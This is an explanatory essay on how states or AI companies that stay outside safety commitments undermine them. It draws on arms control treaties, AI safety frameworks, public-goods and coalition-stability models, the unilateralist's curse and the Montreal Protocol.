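# How much a few holdouts undermine otherwise universal safety commitments

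## What is a holdout, and how can it weaken a promise it never made?

A safety commitment is a promise by states or companies to give up something dangerous, limit it or handle it with care. Governments have made such promises about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, landmines and warships. Since 2023 the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) have made them too. Almost all of these commitments are missing at least one state or company they were meant to include. A few refusals can remove very little of a commitment's value to those who joined, or nearly all of it, and the number of refusals is a poor predictor of how much is lost.

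The Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty against poison gas and similar weapons, had 193 member states in August 2025. The *Annual Report on the Implementation of the Action Plan* (2025) from the OPCW, the organisation that carries out the treaty, lists four states outside it: Israel, which signed in 1993 but never ratified, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan, which never signed. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, which outlaws victim-triggered landmines, now binds 162 countries according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), or about four states in five. The Week's *Why are Finland and other nations leaving the land mine treaty?* notes that the United States, Russia and China never signed, so the count doesn't show that the three largest military powers are missing. Equal counts can also mislead. Like the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation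 Treaty lacks just four states, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025), but two of them, India and Pakistan, tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

### Who counts as a holdout

A holdout is a state or company that could join a commitment, matters to its purpose, and openly stays out. A member has accepted the commitment, whether or not it complies. A commitment is universal when every state or company it addresses has accepted it. Journalists use "holdout" more loosely. Global Issues' *Even if Syria Complies on Chemical Arms, Six Others Still at Large* (2013) applied it to all seven states then outside the chemical treaty, including Angola and Syria. The narrower definition used here excludes several kinds of actor that do a different sort of damage.

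Syria, which joined the chemical weapons treaty in 2013, is an example of a member that cheats. The OPCW has since obtained more evidence that the former government withheld information on the extent of its weapons programme (OPCW, 2026). Other states can plan around an open refusal to join, but a hidden breach catches them unprepared because they relied on the promise. A state that openly refuses may still be secretive about its weapons. North Korea, for example, gave no formal response to the OPCW's attempts at contact in the year to August 2025.

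A member that withdraws becomes a holdout on the day its exit takes effect, if it matters to the commitment's purpose. The departure itself also does some harm, because the other members had made plans that relied on it staying. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have all withdrawn from the Mine Ban Treaty. Ukraine instead announced that it would "suspend" the treaty. The other members rejected the move because the treaty has no such option and bars a country at war from withdrawing (Abramson 2026, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*). Ukraine therefore remains a member, though it has been using mines.

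Some holdouts accept part of a commitment. A company might agree to test its models for dangerous abilities but refuse to promise that it will stop if it finds them, which makes it a holdout only for the part it refuses. Some states accept part of a rule without signing anything. For years the United States declined to join the Mine Ban Treaty but followed much of it as its own policy, producing no new mines and using almost none.

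Some holdouts are too weak to matter. South Sudan has no known chemical arsenal, so its joining the chemical weapons treaty would do more to complete the membership list than to reduce danger. But weakness can be temporary. In a 2025 AI safety law, California's legislature found that smaller companies, or companies behind the leaders, may pose catastrophic risks in the future.

### Four channels of damage

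A holdout breaks no promise, but it can still weaken the commitment, most obviously by doing what the members gave up. Russia, which never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, has laid mines widely in its invasion of Ukraine. An AI company outside a safety commitment could likewise build a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, without any member's involvement.

A holdout can also weaken a promise indirectly, by supplying others. In November 2024 the United States, which had not joined the treaty banning antipersonnel mines, announced that it would give them to Ukraine, then a member of the treaty. The nearest equivalent in AI is the open-weight model, whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine how it behaves) anyone can download, run and modify. A single release makes the model available to everyone, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

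Under competitive pressure, members weaken a promise themselves by loosening their own conduct because a holdout is not restrained. The five countries that left the Mine Ban Treaty gave Russia's war as their reason, and three of them plan to start making mines again. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a similar fear that a slowdown that "simply lets the least cautious actors catch up" could leave everyone less safe. Such claims deserve some suspicion, since a member that wants looser rules for its own reasons can use the holdout as an excuse. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that Anthropic's piece did not look like a genuine call to slow down.

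The legitimacy effect is a change in how far others regard a rule as rightful and binding, caused by who accepts or refuses it. The Stimson Center's *Undermining a Landmark Landmine Convention* argues that the American shipments, after decades of respect for the treaty's spirit, led to the treaty's deterioration. The evidence that they caused it is thin. The first withdrawal announcements came a few months after the shipments began, but the departing governments pointed to Russia, and a long border with Russia seems enough to explain their decision. The Soviet rejection of the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control, shows more clearly how a refusal can challenge a rule's fairness. According to a study reviewed in Hatz (2025), *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, the Soviet Union turned the plan down because it saw an attempt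 to lock in American dominance. Other states can share such a grievance even if they never wanted nuclear weapons. A refusal can also discredit the holdout and leave the rule intact.

A holdout can be harmless in one way and damaging in another. After the mine treaty took effect, the United States used the banned weapons only once, in Afghanistan in 2002, and it paid for more mine clearance than any other country. Until a directive of December 2025 widened the permitted use, almost all the damage it could do came from supplying mines and weakening the treaty's legitimacy.

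### Strategic weight

Comparing holdouts requires a common measure. Strategic weight is the share of a commitment's possible benefit that disappears because a given holdout stays out. Let U be the benefit if everyone joins, N the benefit with no agreement at all, and H the benefit if everyone joins except the holdout. Then:

strategic weight = (U − H) ÷ (U − N)

In an invented case, a weapon kills 1,000 people a year without any agreement, 100 if every state joins a ban, and 400 if all but one do. The ban could save at most 900 lives a year. With one holdout it saves 300 fewer, so the holdout's weight is one third, although it is a single state out of nearly two hundred. Both comparisons are necessary, because someone who compares the 400 deaths only with universal membership will call the ban a failure, while someone who compares them only with having no ban will call it a success.

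A weight of zero means the holdout's absence changes nothing, and a weight of one means the commitment does no good. The weight exceeds one if the members would have done better with no agreement. According to the Congressional Research Service, critics of arms control fear agreements that the United States keeps and others do not. If the members in the invented case gave up a weapon that had been deterring the holdout, and deaths rose to 1,300, the weight would be 1,200 ÷ 900, or four thirds.

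These quantities are hard to estimate. N is the world as it would be now without the commitment, which may differ a good deal from the world before it. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a comparison of AI governance with earlier arms control, notes that chemical and biological weapons are unreliable, hard to control and often less effective than conventional ones. States might have given up many of them anyway, in which case the treaties caused only part of the decline. U is also uncertain, and estimates of it should not assume full compliance, because a holdout that joins may then cheat, as Syria did.

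Weights also can't simply be added together. Suppose two companies outside a commitment are each ready to publish the same dangerous open-weight model. Either one alone would wipe out nearly all the benefit, so each has a weight close to one, and so does the pair. Persuading only one of them to join would achieve almost nothing. For a group of holdouts, it makes sense to work out the weight of the whole group first, and then how it changes as each one joins. Since nobody observes the worlds being compared, an answer such as "less than a tenth" or "most of it" is usually as exact as the evidence permits.

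### Promises by AI companies

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. The cutoff for "near" is a matter of choice. California's law, archived in AGORA's collection of AI rules as *California SB 53* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. The commitments companies made at a Seoul summit in May 2024 instead cover models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones, a standard that rises as models improve.

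Those companies promised to publish a safety framework, a developer's own rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. The text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) requires each framework to state the level at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, how the company will stay below that level, and what it will do on reaching it. If no safeguard is enough, the company commits not to develop or deploy the model. Sixteen companies signed at Seoul and four more followed. By December 2025 twelve companies had published frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Only ten of the original sixteen are on METR's list. The other six are not holdouts, because they made the promise but had not kept it.

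The Seoul text calls its terms "voluntary commitments". A company accepts them by announcement, faces no penalty for breaking them, and may change its approach if it says so publicly and gives reasons. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that the largest of them have weakened key commitments. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) says the frameworks themselves have "weak teeth" and found that some lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear authority to decide.

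A treaty also depends on consent, but it creates legal duties between states and usually takes longer to leave. Withdrawal from the Mine Ban Treaty, for example, takes at least six months. No police force has authority over the members, so enforcement depends largely on what they are willing to do to one another.

A law binds companies whether or not they agree to it, so no company within California's reach can be a holdout from its statute. The statute requires the large developers it covers to publish a framework, comply with it, and justify any material change within 30 days, or face civil penalties. Each developer still writes most of its framework, so the law mainly turns a company's own promise into a duty. The concern then becomes governments that decline to pass such laws, and the developers based there.

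### How far arms control is a guide to AI

Most of the evidence about holdouts comes from arms control, but AI differs from nuclear weapons in who leads its development. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), citing Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, notes that governments led the development of nuclear weapons, while private companies lead in AI. A treaty normally reaches a company only through a state's law, so either a government or a company can refuse. A willing government may have an unwilling company on its territory, or the reverse.

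AI also changes faster than diplomats can negotiate. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) observes that the nuclear non-proliferation regime took decades to build and still has significant gaps. Anthropic estimates that the length of task AI can reliably complete doubles about every four months. At that pace, it would grow 64-fold during a two-year negotiation, and a company too weak to matter at the start might be a serious holdout by the end.

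The same AI chips, models and training methods serve hospitals, banks and armies, and *The Tragedy of Productivity* argues that either commercial or military rivalry would drive development even if the other eased. An AI holdout thus has more to gain from staying out than a state that keeps poison gas. Some researchers treat advanced chips as the uranium of AI because they are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain. But Hatz notes that, unlike uranium, chips emit no radiation for a detector to find, and that nuclear history has no parallel to the release of a trained model.

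A company's conduct is also hard to observe. Anthropic notes that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos, though this contrast can make arms control seem better verified than it is. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) reports that the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification and that states have notoriously violated it. It adds that no member of the chemical weapons treaty has ever used its right to demand a surprise inspection of another. One of the works in Hatz's review argues that, with enough preparation, checks on chips could make the problem about as manageable as it was for nuclear arms. Those checks are not yet in place, so a company's signature is weak evidence of how it behaves, because a holdout may test its models as carefully as the members do, and a member may not test them carefully at all.

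## When does one holdout cancel everyone else's effort?

How much a holdout matters depends largely on how separate efforts combine into shared safety. Economists treat shared safety as a public good, which benefits those who contribute nothing as much as those who contribute. They long assumed that the supply of a public good is the sum of all contributions. In the 1980s the economist Jack Hirshleifer studied two other rules, under which only the smallest contribution counts, or only the largest. The economist Scott Barrett applied all three rules to relations between states in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). Anomaly (2009), in *Book Review*, describes Barrett's scheme as a spectrum from goods that require every country to goods that require only one. Todd Sandler's chapter in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) adds threshold goods, which provide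 no benefit until contributions are large enough.

### Four ways efforts combine

In each formula, x₁ to xₙ are the contributions of the n participants and X is the safety they all share. The traditional rule is summation:

X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ

Cuts in greenhouse gas emissions add up, because a tonne counts the same wherever it comes from, so a holdout reduces the total by its own share of the possible cuts. Monaco and Montenegro emit so little that, as Anomaly notes, climate policy can succeed without them. The United States, which refused to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, was one of the largest emitters. The loss can exceed the holdout's share if the members' cuts push polluting industries into its territory, which economists call leakage. A hypothetical holdout that accounts for a tenth of the possible cuts would reduce the total by 10% if its emissions stayed the same,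 but by about a third if they rose by a quarter of whatever the members cut.

With a threshold good, T is the amount needed and B the benefit of reaching it:

X = B if x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ ≥ T, and X = 0 otherwise

Herd immunity, the protection that comes from having enough immune people around, has a threshold. Barrett's *Global Disease Eradication* calculates it from R₀, the number of people whom one infected person would infect if everyone were susceptible. If a fraction p of the population is immune, that number falls to (1 − p)R₀, and the disease dies out once it is below one. The critical fraction is therefore 1 − 1/R₀, or 83% for polio, which has an R₀ of about 6. In a town of 1,000 people, 166 could refuse a perfect vaccine and polio would still die out, but the 167th refusal would let it persist. The same decision can therefore matter a great deal or not at all, depending on how many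 people have already refused. In practice the change is more gradual than the formula suggests, because just past the threshold each infected person infects barely more than one other, and most of the town remains safe.

A commitment of this kind can absorb some holdouts if it has slack, but the members need to know where the threshold is. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* explains that a known danger point gives large emitters a selfish reason to cut emissions, provided they expect enough others to do the same. Uncertainty about where that point is removes the reason. Experiments discussed in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* suggest that the uncertainty may have to shrink to between 10% and 30% of the threshold's value before groups act together, and even then the groups in the study did not play it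 safe.

A weakest-link good is a shared benefit whose level the least careful participant sets. Hirshleifer, in *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1985), writes it as a minimum:

X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

Disease eradication fits this rule, because a virus that survives anywhere can return elsewhere. In Barrett's model, a campaign succeeds only if the lowest national vaccination rate reaches the level needed to stop transmission. For polio, 99% coverage in every other country could not make up for 70% in one.

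Even with eradication, one failure need not destroy everything the others have gained. Rich countries had eliminated smallpox at home before the global campaign began. The International Task Force on Global Public Goods cites estimates for 1967 that put their savings from eradication at about $350 million a year, because they could stop vaccinating. If the virus had kept circulating in one country, they would have lost that saving but kept the protection of their vaccines. That country would have cancelled the whole effort if the goal was eradication, but far less of it if the comparison is with a world that never vaccinated.

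A holdout from a weakest-link good also gives the others reason to do less. Effort above the minimum achieves nothing, so the best reply is to match the lowest contribution, as *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) explains. But a participant that wants the good has little to gain by shirking, because it reduces its own benefit along with everyone else's. Harrison and Hirshleifer's experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989) supported the prediction that free-riding, or enjoying the safety that others provide, is least common with weakest-link goods. Barrett shows that disease eradication can be an exception. As other countries eliminate the disease, the last one faces less risk of infection and may decide that finishing isn't worth the expense.

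A best-shot good depends only on the largest contribution:

X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

One of Anomaly's examples is a missile system for diverting an asteroid. If one country builds a system that works, it protects the whole planet, and every other country could refuse to help without making anyone less safe. A refusal matters only if it comes from the most capable country. Suppose that country could build a system with a 90% chance of success, and the next most capable could build one with a 60% chance. If the most capable country refused, the world would lose a third of the benefit.

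Safety commitments mostly require restraint, which makes them the reverse of the asteroid case. If any country can harm everyone by acting alone, then everyone's safety depends on the country with the least restraint, which makes restraint a weakest-link good. Pure weakest-link cases are probably rare. Sandler also describes "weaker-link" goods, where the smallest contribution matters most but extra effort by others partly makes up for a low contribution.

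### Six developers and one holdout

Suppose that six AI developers each have some chance of causing a disaster in a given year: 5% for a careless developer and 1% for a careful one. The numbers are purely illustrative. If the six chances are independent, the total risk is one minus the chance that all six avoid disaster:

total risk = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p₆)

When nobody is careful, the risk is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26.5%. If all six join an agreement and become careful, it falls to 1 − 0.99⁶, or 5.9%. If one stays out and remains careless, it is 1 − 0.99⁵ × 0.95, or 9.7%. The full agreement would remove 20.6 percentage points of risk and the holdout cancels 3.8 of them, so its weight is about 18%. That is slightly more than one sixth, because a developer's care lowers the total risk more when the others are less likely to cause a disaster. The first developer to become careful lowers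 the total by 3.1 points, and the last by 3.8.

If the holdout instead has a 20% chance of causing a disaster outside the agreement, but would become as careful as the rest by joining, the total risk is 38.1% with no agreement, 23.9% with five members and 5.9% with six. Its refusal to join forfeits about 56% of the attainable reduction. That share has tripled because the holdout is more dangerous, even though it is still only one developer out of six.

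The weight also depends on how much joining would change the holdout's behaviour. If joining reduced its risk only to 10%, its weight would be 40%. A holdout that already takes as much care as the members has a weight of zero.

| Assumption | No agreement | Five members | Six members | Share of benefit forfeited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent risks, holdout at 5% | 26.5% | 9.7% | 5.9% | 18% |
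| Independent risks, holdout at 20% | 38.1% | 23.9% | 5.9% | 56% |
| Fully correlated risks, holdout at 5% | 5% | 5% | 1% | 100% |
| Disasters never coincide, holdout at 5% | 30% | 10% | 6% | 17% |
| Local damage, risk to each member's own country | 5% | 1% | 1% | 0% |

Real risks may well be correlated, because developers use similar methods and the same hidden flaw could cause disasters at several of them in the same year. In the extreme case, anything that defeats a careful developer also defeats a careless one, so the total risk equals the highest individual risk, which is 5% if even one developer is careless and 1% if none is. One holdout then cancels everything the other five achieve, although the total risk is lower than it would be with independent chances. If disasters never happened in the same year, the risks would simply add up, and the holdout's weight would be exactly one sixth.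 A shared hazard that strikes regardless of anyone's care raises all three totals but leaves the holdout's weight at 18%.

If damage is local, the answer also depends on whose safety is at stake. Suppose each developer is based in a different country, and a disaster hurts only the country where its developer is based. Each member's country then gets the full benefit of its own developer's care, so the holdout's weight is zero for the members. For the world as a whole, its weight is one sixth if the holdout has a 5% chance of disaster and about half if it has a 20% chance. The members might still want to protect the holdout's citizens or neighbours.

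These calculations assume that a holdout doesn't change how the members behave, which may be too optimistic. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) studies disasters that can happen only once and whose risk depends partly on what others do. In its airline example, an airline that screens its own passengers' bags can still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag transferred from a careless airline, as Pan Am did over Lockerbie in 1988. Screening therefore reduces an airline's risk by less when other airlines don't screen, and some may decide it isn't worth the cost. In the developer example, a member's care lowers the total risk by 3.8 points when everyone else is careful, but by only 3.1 points when the sixth developer is a holdout with a 20% chance of disaster. That difference could make it rational for a member to spend less on safety, even if it didn't compete with the holdout for customers.

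Conversely, Heal and Kunreuther show that one firm's decision to invest in security can make it worthwhile for all the others to invest too. Recruiting such a firm would therefore reduce risk by more than the danger it poses itself, and any estimate of its importance should include the precautions that others don't take while it stays out.

### The unilateralist's curse

One actor can undo everyone else's restraint without being careless. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider actors who all want what is best for everyone but judge it differently. If any one of them can impose an outcome on all, the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic about it. They imagine twenty countries, each able to cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide that the risks are too great,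 but the twentieth thinks the benefits are larger and goes ahead, and all twenty live with the result.

The mathematics resembles an auction, in which the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize. Let V be the true value of the action to everyone, and suppose each of N actors forms an estimate equal to V plus a random error. Each acts if its estimate is above zero. When V is negative, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead by mistake is:

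P = 1 − F(−V)ᴺ

Here F(−V) is the chance that a single actor's error is too small to make a harmful action look good. Suppose V is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single actor then mistakes the harmful action for a good one 16% of the time. The chance that at least one actor makes this mistake is about 50% with four actors, 65% with six, and 97% with twenty. The risk rises even though no individual is more reckless, because the highest estimate drifts further above the truth as the group grows, even as the average tends to become more accurate.

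If the six actors promise to go ahead only when more than half of them are in favour, the chance of a mistaken action falls from 65% to below 1%. If one actor stays out and the other five still vote among themselves, the chance is about 18%, so the holdout cancels roughly 28% of the benefit. That figure assumes that the holdout's judgement is no different from anyone else's. But an actor may refuse to join because it has already decided that the action is a good idea. It will then go ahead whatever the others agree, which cancels the whole benefit and gives it a weight of one. Since actors choose whether to join, a weight of one is sometimes the better estimate.

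Something similar may have happened with nuclear secrets. Until the late 1970s, perhaps only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all four had decided not to reveal it. Staff at the *Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed that secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether this did more harm than good. They also point out that the curse can work in reverse. If a treaty takes effect only once every signatory has ratified it, the most pessimistic signatory decides the outcome, and one mistaken refusal can block a good agreement.

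The model has several limits. It assumes that actors make independent errors, but real actors often read the same evidence and make the same mistakes. If all the actors made exactly the same error, the chance of a harmful action would stay at 16% however many there were. The model also assumes good intentions, so we can learn little from it about a holdout that knows an action harms others and profits from it anyway. And actors who know about the curse can correct for it by demanding stronger evidence before they act alone. Under one set of assumptions, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of four actors should go ahead only if its estimate of the action's value is at least one standard deviation above zero.

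Critics also question whether acting alone is usually bad. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, lists people who did great good by defying those around them, including Harriet Tubman, who helped enslaved people escape, and Ignaz Semmelweis, a pioneer of hand-washing in medicine. Bostrom and colleagues concede that more conformity might not have improved history. The post also argues that where caution is needed, as with weapons technology, people already understand the harm and well-meaning mavericks are a minor factor. That is a fair objection to using the curse as a general argument for deference, but it is less reassuring when informed, well-meaning people disagree widely about the dangers of a new technology.

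Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, makes a similar distinction. Institutions often contain the problem. For instance, a researcher who is too optimistic about a new drug does little damage because many later stages of testing exist to catch side effects. The curse matters most with rare but extreme harms, weak regulation and new technologies, and Armstrong thought future AI would combine all three. Where no institution exists, the actors can sometimes create one. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 produced guidelines for resuming the work.

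### When restraint depends on the weakest link

In the mid-nineteenth century Australia had almost no wild rabbits, although many people could have introduced them. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a grazier, imported a dozen or two for hunting. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland, and Bostrom and colleagues use the case as an example of a unilateral mistake. It also shows what makes restraint a weakest-link good. Nobody could reverse the release, the rabbits spread far beyond Austin's land, other landowners had no adequate defence, and a couple of dozen animals were enough to start the spread.

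A holdout matters less when others can reverse the harm. The members may still lose a lot through the delay and the work of repair, but their loss is limited. The International Task Force on Global Public Goods expected the ozone layer to begin recovering by about 2016, after a treaty had led countries to wind down nearly all production of the chemicals that destroy it. A country that joined late would have slowed the recovery without making it impossible.

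A holdout can make the members' precautions useless only if the harm it causes spreads beyond its borders. Careless use of antibiotics in one country, for example, can breed resistant bacteria that travellers carry to countries with strict rules. An effective defence can keep such harm out. Smallpox vaccines protected rich countries for as long as the virus survived elsewhere, though at a continuing cost. With no vaccine against a newly engineered virus, those countries would depend on the restraint of every laboratory able to make it.

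The scale of resources needed to cause harm determines how many actors can be the weakest link. Monaco could not noticeably warm the planet by burning more oil, but Armstrong thinks most cities could afford to cool it with sulphates. If a dangerous AI system required one of the world's largest computing clusters, only the few companies and governments that have one would need to join a commitment. If it required only a downloaded model and a modest computer, any one of millions of people could undo the commitment.

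## Why do some stay out, and what has brought them in?

Some holdouts think the members have misjudged the danger. Others share the members' fears but refuse to join because they can free-ride on the members' restraint. In economists' standard model, free-riding is so tempting that a voluntary agreement keeps about three members, however many actors there are. Real agreements can keep far more. Every state has joined the treaty that protects the ozone layer, after its early members raised the cost of staying out and reduced the cost of joining.

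### Why voluntary agreements tend to stay small

Suppose N actors each choose how much effort, q, to put into safety. Each gains b from every unit of effort that anyone makes, and pays cq²/2 for its own effort, so every further unit costs it more than the last:

payoff = b × (total effort) − cq²/2

An actor that considers only its own payoff adds effort until the next unit would cost it as much as it brings in. At effort q, the next unit costs cq and brings in b, so the actor stops at q = b/c. With ten such actors, each gains 10 from the total effort and bears a cost of ½ for its own, which leaves 9.5 (all payoffs here are in units of b²/c).

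Now let k of the actors form a coalition and choose the effort that is best for the k of them together. A unit of effort is worth kb to the group, so each member goes on until q = kb/c. Each outsider still makes one unit of effort (in units of b/c), so the total is k² from the members and N − k from the rest. The payoffs are:

member: M(k) = k² + (N − k) − k²/2 = k²/2 − k + N

outsider: O(k) = k² + (N − k) − ½

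Everyone gains from the coalition, but outsiders gain more, because they enjoy the same total effort and pay only ½ each instead of k²/2.

A stable coalition is a group that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. According to Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026), in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*, the economist Claude d'Aspremont and colleagues devised this test in 1983 to study price cartels. Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco applied it to environmental treaties ten years later, as did Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*. The condition on members is internal stability. A member that leaves becomes an outsider to a coalition of k − 1, so it stays only if M(k) is at least O(k − 1):

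M(k) − O(k − 1) = (k²/2 − k + N) − (k² − 3k + N + 3/2) = (k − 1)(3 − k)/2

This is positive for two members, zero for three and negative for any larger number. N cancels out, so the limit is the same for ten actors as for two hundred. External stability, the condition on outsiders, requires O(k) to be at least M(k + 1). This simplifies to k(k − 2)/2 ≥ 0, which holds for any coalition of two or more. Coalitions of two and three therefore meet both conditions, and no larger coalition does.

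| Members out of ten | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each outsider | Payoff to a member that leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9.5 | – |
| 2 | 10 | 11.5 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 15.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 21.5 | 15.5 |
| 9 | 41.5 | 81.5 | 65.5 |
| 10 | 50 | – | 81.5 |

All ten actors would be far better off in a full coalition, where each gets 50. But an actor that leaves can cut its own effort from ten units to one. The other nine then cut theirs from ten units to nine each, because they no longer take the leaver's benefit into account. The leaver loses the benefit of 18 units of effort but saves 49.5 in costs, so it ends up with 81.5 instead of 50.

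The damage from that one departure is modest. The nine remaining members get 41.5 each, compared with 9.5 if there were no agreement, so the holdout's strategic weight is about 21% if we count only the members' benefit and 11% if we count everyone's. But all the others are tempted to leave too, and by the time only three members remain, the seven holdouts have eliminated 88% of the possible benefit. The first holdout did not create that temptation, which is slightly weaker with nine members than with ten. In this model, a single refusal is better understood as a result of the agreement's bad design than as the cause of its collapse.

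### What the bleak result depends on

Grabisch and colleagues trace the small coalitions to the stability test, in which a leaver expects everyone else to carry on with the agreement. If the other nine would abandon it instead, a leaver would get 9.5 instead of 81.5, and all ten would stay. But the nine do better by carrying on, so the leaver has little reason to believe such a threat. Some later models fall between these two assumptions. Their members are farsighted, meaning that they work out which further departures or arrivals their own move would set off, and the resulting coalition can be any size.

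Grabisch and colleagues also add a penalty for leaving to their own model and find that it can produce larger stable coalitions. In the ten-actor example, a penalty of 1.5 is enough to keep a fourth member in, while keeping all ten takes 31.5. The penalty has to increase because each member has to do more in a larger coalition.

A coalition can also keep members by asking less of them. If it requires only 30% of the effort that would be best for the group, ten members contribute three units each, the same as in the three-member coalition, and each gets 25.5. A member that left would get 24.8, so nobody leaves. This agreement achieves 40% of the possible benefit, more than three times as much as the more demanding one that only three actors would keep.

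Near-universal membership can therefore be a sign of weak terms. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, notes that almost every country had joined the UN's framework treaty on climate change and compliance was perfect, but the treaty did not require any country to cut emissions. The simple model also leaves out differences between actors. Grabisch and colleagues review work in which large coalitions of unequal countries were stable only if they included countries that contributed little to the common good. Such a treaty would have many members but still lack the ones that matter most.

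The model also assumes that protection depends on the sum of everyone's efforts. Free-riding is less tempting with a weakest-link good, where protection depends on the lowest effort, but only for an actor that fears the harm as much as the members do.

### How the ozone treaty reached everyone

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits the production and use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. These chemicals do the same damage wherever anyone releases them, so countries' efforts add up, and free-riding should have been a serious problem. The negotiators dealt with it partly through a minimum participation rule, under which a treaty has no force until enough states have joined. *Article 16* of the protocol, published by the UN Environment Programme, required ratification by at least eleven countries that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's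 1986 consumption of the chemicals.

Such a rule protects early joiners from having to act alone, and it can make each of them indispensable. If the agreement in the ten-actor example needed seven members to start, each of the seven would join, because each would get 27.5 with the agreement and 9.5 without it. The other three would stay out and get 51.5 each, because the rule gives nobody beyond the required number a reason to join. The rule also does much less to keep members in once the agreement has started. If one of the seven then left, the other six would carry on, because they would get 22 each by doing so and 9.5 by giving up. The Kyoto Protocol also had a minimum participation rule, and Barrett judges that it did little to change behaviour.

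Unlike Kyoto, the ozone treaty banned some trade with non-members. The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) describes how the ban expanded. From January 1990, members could not import the main chemicals from non-members, and from 1993 they could not export to them either. They later banned imports of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators and fire extinguishers. They also considered extending the ban to goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, which would have covered much of the electronics industry. Technical experts advised against this because often no test could show whether a manufacturer had used CFCs.

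The trade ban depended more on a state's conduct than on whether it had joined the treaty. Under UNEP's *Article 4*, members could keep importing from a state outside the treaty if it complied fully with the limits and reported its data. A holdout that behaves like a member barely weakens the treaty, so members had little reason to punish it.

South Korea is the clearest case of the ban helping to bring a country in. Its chemical industry supplied 36% of domestic consumption in 1989 and 52% in 1990, and could probably have met all of it. The expected cost of switching to substitutes was also well above the aid on offer. But Korea exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and the treaty threatened its access to American and European markets. It joined in 1992. The OECD study points out that this pressure grew with membership, because each new member left the outsiders with fewer trading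 partners.

India and China made it clear that they would join the Montreal Protocol only if they received enough financial help. Together they had nearly 40% of the world's population, and a rapid rise in their use of refrigerators could have outweighed the cuts made elsewhere. In 1990 the members agreed to create a fund to cover the extra costs of developing countries, which already had ten additional years to comply. The fund's first budget was $160 million for three years, with another $80 million for the accession of India and China. Contributions had reached nearly $5.1 billion by May 2023, according to UNEP's *Facts and figures on ozone protection*.

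The Montreal Protocol had 163 members by 1997. On 16 September 2009 it and its parent convention became the first treaties in UN history that every state had ratified, according to *Treaties and Decisions*, an archived page from the ozone secretariat. UNEP now counts 198 parties and reports that they have phased out 99% of the controlled chemicals.

It is hard to tell how much of this the trade ban achieved. The OECD study concludes that nobody can separate its effect from those of the fund, the extra time, public concern and the signals from large manufacturers that CFCs had no future. The ban was clearly not enough by itself, since hardly any developing country except Mexico joined before the members agreed to pay. Joining did not immediately limit consumption either. The extra time allowed China's consumption to nearly double between 1986 and 1994, and India's to nearly triple.

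The early members also made joining easier for everyone else. *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* compares substitutes for CFCs with similar molecules unrelated to ozone. After the treaty, patents on the substitutes rose by 400% relative to the comparison group, and scientific articles by 500%. This is evidence against the common view that the alternatives were ready before the treaty, and it suggests that an incomplete agreement can make holdouts more likely to join by reducing what they would have to give up.

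Still, ozone was an unusually easy case. Barrett notes that ozone loss harmed every country, that replacing the chemicals responsible cost little compared with the skin cancer it prevented, and that the companies making those chemicals were best placed to sell the substitutes.

### Climate clubs

Carbon dioxide is much more expensive to give up. In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) used an economic model of 15 countries and regions to test whether a trade penalty could work for carbon emissions too. Club members would each adopt a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members, regardless of how much carbon went into the goods, because the tariff's purpose is to make countries join. In the model, a small tariff also benefits the country that charges it, which makes the threat easier to believe than one that hurts both sides.

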